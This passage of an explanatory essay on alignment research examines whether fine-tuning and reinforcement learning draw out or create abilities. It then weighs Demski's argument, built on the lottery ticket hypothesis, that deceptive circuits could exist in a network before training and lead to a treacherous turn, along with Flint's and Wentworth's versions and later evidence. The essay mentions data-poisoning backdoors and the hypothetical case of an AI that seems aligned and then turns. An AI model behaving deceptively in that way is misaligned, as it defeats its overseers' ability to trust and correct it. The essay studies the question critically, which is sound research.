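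The contractors also preferred a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. It is hard to believe that the small model had more hidden knowledge than one over a hundred times its size. The contractors must have preferred it largely because it did what they asked, so a large jump in helpfulness is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Even after fine-tuning, InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories without questioning the claim.

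The result falls between "moderately well" and "quite well" on Demski's scale. Ouyang and colleagues called it "good news" for their method as a way to align models with little loss of performance, which was the interpretation Demski had worried about. They had grounds for it because they were judging the method.

### Drawing out ability or creating it

The closest later work to Flint's test is *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), which studies models that fail to correct their own errors. It gave 14 models the same error either in the user's message or in their own answer. On average, they were 64.5 percent less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own answer. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction cut this gap by 76 percent, and adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3 percent without any training. These results show that the models had an ability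 they weren't using. But planted errors like these may exaggerate how much ability goes unused. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent.

There is a larger dispute about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, now a standard way to improve a model's reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model failed before this training and solved after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and about 24 percent of its single attempts were correct. But longer training seemed to add a modest amount of reasoning ability.

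Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, brought out ability with even less intervention. They fixed the first two tokens of every answer from base models, which have not yet had this reinforcement learning. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks, and the second was the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained by reinforcement learning.

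The results are less clear on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, on which reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 10 to 19.3 percent. Starting each answer with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of that gain. Letting the trained model choose the token wherever its top choice differed from the base model's, about 4 percent of the time, recovered 90.5 percent. The base model wrote everything else, so it already had most of the skill. But using the base model's own top choice at such points recovered only about half of the gain, so a few important decisions had to come from the trained model.

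Other researchers argue that training does create abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) holds that training combines simple skills into chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that both sides can be right, since training makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. For Demski's scale, this means the size of an improvement cannot show how much of the ability the model already had.

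Wang and colleagues also investigated why a word with as little meaning as "Okay" makes a difference. "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic step-by-step reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's training data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model on a tenth of the usual amount. When forced to begin with "Chicken", this model was 37.2 percent accurate, compared with 2.4 percent for a model retrained on the unedited data. The latter responded to one factorization problem by making up a different problem about chicken nuggets.

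## Lottery tickets and whether deception could exist before training

Demski's third claim is that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that deceptive circuits already exist in a network before training, when its weights are still random. Researchers disagree about a similar question, whether fine-tuning creates a model's abilities or draws out existing ones.

### Subnetworks that train well

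Engineers can often *prune* a trained network, deleting over 90 percent of its weights, without losing accuracy. If they train the pruned network from scratch, though, it usually does worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way around this:

1. Give a network random starting weights.
2. Train it.
3. Prune the weights that ended up closest to zero.
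4. Reset each surviving weight to its own starting value.
5. Train this smaller network alone and compare it with the original.

In most of their experiments they repeated the cycle, pruning a little each time. They hypothesize that a randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that, trained alone, can match the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. They call this subnetwork a *winning ticket*. If θ₀ is the list of starting weights and *m* is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep, then the subnetwork starts with weights *m* ⊙ θ₀, the two lists multiplied entry by entry. The hypothesis is that some mask with very few ones produces a winning ticket.

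A ticket's starting weights matter as well as its choice of connections. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, a ticket with 21 percent of the weights reached its lowest error on held-out data 38 percent sooner than the full network. The same connections with fresh random weights took about two and a half times as long as the ticket and were half a percentage point less accurate.

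Frankle and Carbin also offered what they called an untested conjecture, that training a full network works by finding and training a well-initialized subset of its weights. Larger networks would then learn more easily because they contain more candidate subsets. Demski's worry depends on something like this conjecture, because we can't infer what ordinary training does with a trainable subnetwork from the fact that it exists. People often confuse the two claims. LessWrong's index page *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* defines the hypothesis as the claim that networks get most of their performance from subnetworks that approximate the final policy before training begins. But when Frankle and Carbin tested whether winning weights start close to their final values, they found that these weights move further during training than the others do.

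### Demski's two training regimes

Demski's argument in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* compares the training that engineers actually carry out, T, with an imaginary alternative, T':

1. Someone clever enough could design T' so that the network behaves the same, or nearly the same, on everything in T but behaves malignly on some other inputs. Research on backdoors, where an attacker tampers with training data to plant hidden behaviour, suggests that this is feasible.
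2. If training works by finding tickets, the ticket that makes T' work is already in the network when engineers train it on T.
3. Training on T has no reason to reject that ticket, which performs well on T. So it may well find the ticket, and the engineers may get a network that behaves as if they had used T'.

The outcome would be a *treacherous turn*, in which a system seems aligned until an opportune moment and then changes its behaviour. Demski originally devised the argument to discredit one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis by showing that it led to a conclusion he thought "pretty silly". The mere existence of T' did not seem to him a good enough reason to expect a treacherous turn, but he was less sure by the time he wrote the post.

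The same argument supports other silly conclusions. Someone could design a regime that makes a network answer in rhyme whenever a question mentions Portugal. It would follow that the ticket for this behaviour is already in the network, and that T would not select against it if none of T's examples mention Portugal. Nobody expects a network trained on T to do this. The argument shows that T leaves much of the network's behaviour undetermined, and anyone who expects deception in particular needs a further reason to think that deceptive tickets are common or easy to find. Misbehaving on some inputs also falls well short of deceptive alignment, which requires a policy to cooperate with training to protect its own goal.

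Demski also applies the argument more narrowly, to safety proposals that rely on a "basin of corrigibility". A corrigible system lets people correct it, and the hope is that a system that starts out corrigible enough will stay that way under the right sort of training. This is an argument by induction, so it needs a starting point as well as a step. Demski thinks most proposals concentrate on the step and may just assume that a random network isn't actively deceptive. If deceptive circuits are there from the beginning, a technique that assumes their absence has no valid starting point.

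One commenter doubted that a trace of deception would matter. People who are bad at lying gain nothing by trying, and there might likewise be easier ways for training to improve a slightly deceptive network, some of which would make it less deceptive. On this view, training strengthens deception only after the network is good enough at it for it to help. Demski agreed that this was possible, but said that the threshold will differ between training methods and that anyone making a basin argument has to account for it.

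### Flint's restatement and a reader's correction

Flint keeps the point of Abram's argument but omits most of the reasoning. Flint quotes Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, then describes a network as a weighted combination of a huge number of sparse subnetworks, and training as identifying the trainable ones. Flint says there may be deceptive subnetworks among them, "as suggested by the feasibility of data poisoning backdoor attacks." If so, it won't be enough to avoid introducing deception during training.

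T and T' do not appear, and without them it is hard to see why backdoors are relevant, since an attacker who plants a backdoor introduces bad behaviour during training. A ticket can also be trainable without being deceptive. A winning ticket in the original sense is a set of weights that learns well, and what it learns depends on the data.

A reader replied under Flint's post that Demski had been worried about the scarier "tangent space hypothesis", not the "vanilla" version that Flint discussed. According to LessWrong, Wentworth proposed the tangent space version on 18 April 2021, two days before Demski's post. Flint could hardly have known from Demski's post which version he meant, because Demski refers there only to "some versions" of the hypothesis and says he had no room to go through them. Demski mentions the tangent space version in the comments.

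### Tickets in the tangent space

Write a network as a function f(x, θ) of its input x and its weights θ. Training starts from θ₀ and changes the weights by some amount Δθ. If the change is small, the new network is approximately

f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ₀),

where ∂f/∂θ measures how much the output responds to a slight change in each weight. Every choice of Δθ gives a different function of x, and the set of all these functions is the *parameter tangent space*. In Wentworth's version, each of the functions is a ticket. He was drawing on research which found that the weights of very large networks change only slightly during training, so that training comes close to solving the linear formula above for a Δθ that fits the data. There are usually many solutions, because large networks have far more weights than they need, and Wentworth describes training as picking one of them effectively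 at random.

A network with two weights illustrates this. Let f = a·tanh(bx), with a and b both starting at 1, and let the only training point be x = 1, y = 1. The untrained network outputs tanh(1), or about 0.762, which is 0.238 too low. In the linear approximation, the output at x = 1 rises by 0.762 per unit of a and by 0.420 per unit of b. We can therefore fit the point by raising a alone by 0.238/0.762 = 0.313, by raising b alone by 0.238/0.420 = 0.568, or by any combination of changes that satisfies 0.762Δa + 0.420Δb = 0.238.

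| Change to the weights | Linear formula at x = 1 | Linear formula at x = 2 | Actual network at x = 1 | Actual network at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + 0.313 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| b + 0.568 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| a + 0.240, b + 0.132 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.21 |

All three tickets fit the training data perfectly according to the linear formula, but they disagree at x = 2, where there are no data. If x = 2 stands for a situation that arises only after deployment, this is a small version of Demski's T and T', because a ticket that behaves well there and one that doesn't get the same training score.

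The table also shows two weaknesses in the lottery picture. One is that the ticket that changes only b doesn't exist in the actual network. With a fixed at 1, the output never reaches 1 however large b becomes, because tanh is always below 1. The linear formula is wrong there, though Wentworth's claim is about networks with vastly more than two weights, where each weight needs to move much less.

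The other weakness is that the choice between tickets isn't random once we know the randomly chosen starting weights, θ₀. Gradient descent on the linear formula changes a and b in proportion to their effects on the output, which leads to the bottom row, the smallest change that fits the point. So a ticket that scores perfectly may still have no chance of winning if another perfect ticket is closer to the starting weights.

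This matters for the fullest statement of the worry, which came from a commenter Flint later credits only as "Daniel". He wrote that in the tangent space version, training discards every ticket that scores less than perfectly and randomly selects one of the rest. High-scoring deceptive agents are among the tickets from the start, and are as likely to be selected as any other high-scoring ticket. Since they should outnumber high-scoring aligned agents, he argued, we should expect deception.

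The claim that deceptive agents are in the majority gives a reason, missing from Demski's version, to worry about deception more than about Portugal. Daniel didn't defend the claim in the thread, but said he was working on a longer version of the argument. One commenter agreed that this was scarier and looked forward to hearing why deceptive agents should be in the majority. Even if they are, the argument works only if training chooses more or less evenly among perfect tickets, which it doesn't do in the example.

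### In what sense the network contains a deceptive agent

Another reply under Flint's post pointed out that a rock "contains" many deceptive agents in the same sense, if we view it as a giant mixture of computations. We could surely find some interpretation under which the rock implements one, but that gives us no reason to fear the rock, because the agent would come from our interpretation.

A commenter on Demski's post made a related objection. Suppose somebody could brainwash you to turn murderous on hearing a codeword and otherwise act exactly as you do now. The "ticket" that makes this possible is already inside you, but that ticket is just you, and the codeword will have no effect because nobody has brainwashed you. Likewise, T' may create the deception rather than find it. The commenter also suggested that even if the deceptive ticket is present from the start, benign tickets that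 score equally well may outnumber it and make the network as a whole behave well.

Demski accepted that either suggestion might resolve the concern. He said the first fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would relieve the concern, but seems less consistent with the tangent space version. He thought the second, about numbers, might work if the math worked out for a particular basin argument. He said his overall claim holds either way, because he was claiming only that such arguments need to address the starting state.

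That claim seems right, but also quite modest. Someone defending a basin argument could address the starting state by saying that an untrained network produces noise and isn't pursuing anything. Deceptive tickets would count against that answer only if they were present in a stronger sense than they are in a rock.

Flint's later post, *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (14 May 2021), examines how ready-made the tickets are. Unlike the earlier post, it separates the hypothesis from the conjecture, and it stresses that a winning ticket is trainable rather than already trained. Flint reports that researchers at Uber AI took an untrained network and changed it only by applying masks, which set some of its random weights to zero. Some masks brought the error on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, down to 20 percent. This is remarkable for a network with no training,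 since guessing among ten digits would give an error of 90 percent. It is still a poor result for a digit classifier, since a simple linear method gets 12 percent wrong and trained image networks get 0.18 percent wrong.

The Uber researchers suggested that masking is itself a form of training. This is also the natural answer to the rock example, since somebody has to use the data to find the mask. Flint adds that a given subnetwork's output may not appear at any neuron in the full network, because each neuron mixes contributions from a vast number of overlapping subnetworks. Tickets found with one dataset also train well on others, which would be odd if they already contained the solution to a particular task.

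A commenter on the follow-up cited papers that seem to contradict some of this. The papers prove that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that match a trained network's accuracy without any training. One proof needs a random network only twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the target's size. So solutions can exist before training, under some mask. But the proof would work for any target network of that size, and it doesn't show that gradient descent, which applies no mask, would find any of these solutions.

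### Selection or construction

Flint says he doesn't yet understand Wentworth's proposal and asks whether its tickets are subnetworks, points in the tangent space or some combination. Wentworth replied that subnetworks are no longer particularly relevant. He said the common theme in a family of lottery ticket hypotheses is that the starting weights fix a space of models, and training mostly chooses one of them rather than building one bit by bit. The important question for inner alignment is whether training is "a selection process rather than a construction process".

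His clearest example of selection is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that starts with every possible program, including deceptive ones, and gives more weight to those that predict the data. Evolution, by contrast, took a long time to build anything much like an agent. If training resembles evolution, there should be a period when a network is too simple to deceive anyone, and a basin argument can start from there.

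The tangent space fits awkwardly on Wentworth's side of this contrast. A program in Solomonoff induction is written out in full before any data arrive, whereas a function in the tangent space is a weighted sum that nobody has computed yet. Fitting a straight line to points is the same kind of procedure, and we could describe it either as selecting from all possible lines or as constructing one.

The linear formula restricts what training can reach, because the values of ∂f/∂θ that it sums are fixed by the random starting weights. Wentworth himself finds it implausible that a new network has a neuron that already responds to dogs. A deceptive agent is much more complicated than a dog detector, and to be a ticket it would have to be some weighted sum of those random values. With billions of them that may be possible, but it isn't obvious, and the argument depends on it.

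### Later evidence on tickets

Even the original hypothesis needs qualifying for large networks. Frankle and Carbin tested it only on image classification with small datasets, and they found winning tickets in their deeper networks only when they raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) then found that pruned subnetworks reach full accuracy only if they are stable, meaning that training runs with different random data orders end up in the same connected region of good solutions. Small networks trained on MNIST are stable from initialization. Large networks trained on ImageNet become stable only after some early training (1 to 7 percent of the total, according to Flint), so researchers have to reset the surviving weights to their values from that point.

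So for large networks, the kind that matter to Demski, the standard procedure doesn't find winning tickets in the untrained weights. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) reports that a more stable training method lets researchers reset large networks all the way to initialization. The hypothesis therefore holds for networks trained this way, though the winning tickets still have to learn their task.

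The conjecture has fared worse. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, accept the experimental finding about trainable subnetworks but argue that the lottery is a misleading metaphor for it, because a real winning ticket wins whatever other tickets its owner holds. To test whether the same is true of networks, they trained networks of four hidden neurons to imitate another network of the same size. They then took the starting weights that led to success and added neurons with random weights. With one extra neuron, only about 65 percent of runs succeeded. In a larger image classifier, they restored some of the connections pruned from Frankle and Carbin's type of winning ticket, with starting values chosen to oppose the ticket's first step of learning, and accuracy fell.

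Martinelli and colleagues also tested the idea that large networks succeed because they hold more tickets. A network with eight hidden neurons contains 70 different groups of four. If each group were an independent ticket that failed half the time, all 70 would fail together less than once in a billion billion attempts. Measured failure rates fall with size, but far more slowly than this reasoning predicts, because the groups share neurons and affect one another's learning. The researchers prefer to explain the improvement by "escape dimensions". A small network can get stuck where no small change to its weights helps, and adding neurons creates new directions in which it can improve.

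These results weaken the step from T' to T, since a deceptive subnetwork could be present at the start and still fail to develop because of the weights around it. They also weaken the reassuring reply about numbers, because if tickets don't compete independently, we can't predict the outcome by counting the benign ones.

Some evidence points the other way. PulseAugur, a news site that publishes machine-written summaries, describes a toy-model study in which winning tickets began close to their final representations and training acted as a selection process. We would most expect this in toy models with very simple features, because a simple feature such as an edge detector is more likely to turn up by chance than a complex one such as a dog detector. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2025) studied networks that memorize their training data long before they learn to generalize. Tickets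 taken from the period when a network generalizes well greatly shorten that delay. This shows that a ticket's structure matters, but the researchers used a trained network to identify that structure.

The tangent space version avoids most of the criticism from Martinelli and colleagues because it doesn't depend on subnetworks. Their account also supports part of it, since they find that in a wide enough network, almost any starting point has a perfect solution nearby, and there are many such solutions. Research cited by a commenter on Rauno Arike's *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) challenges the linear formula more directly. In that research, the linear approximation performs substantially worse than real training, even for ordinary networks with none of the features of modern language models. If the approximation falls short there, training must be doing something that the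 components fixed at initialization don't allow, and a network could acquire circuits for deception, or for recognizing dogs, that were not among its tickets.
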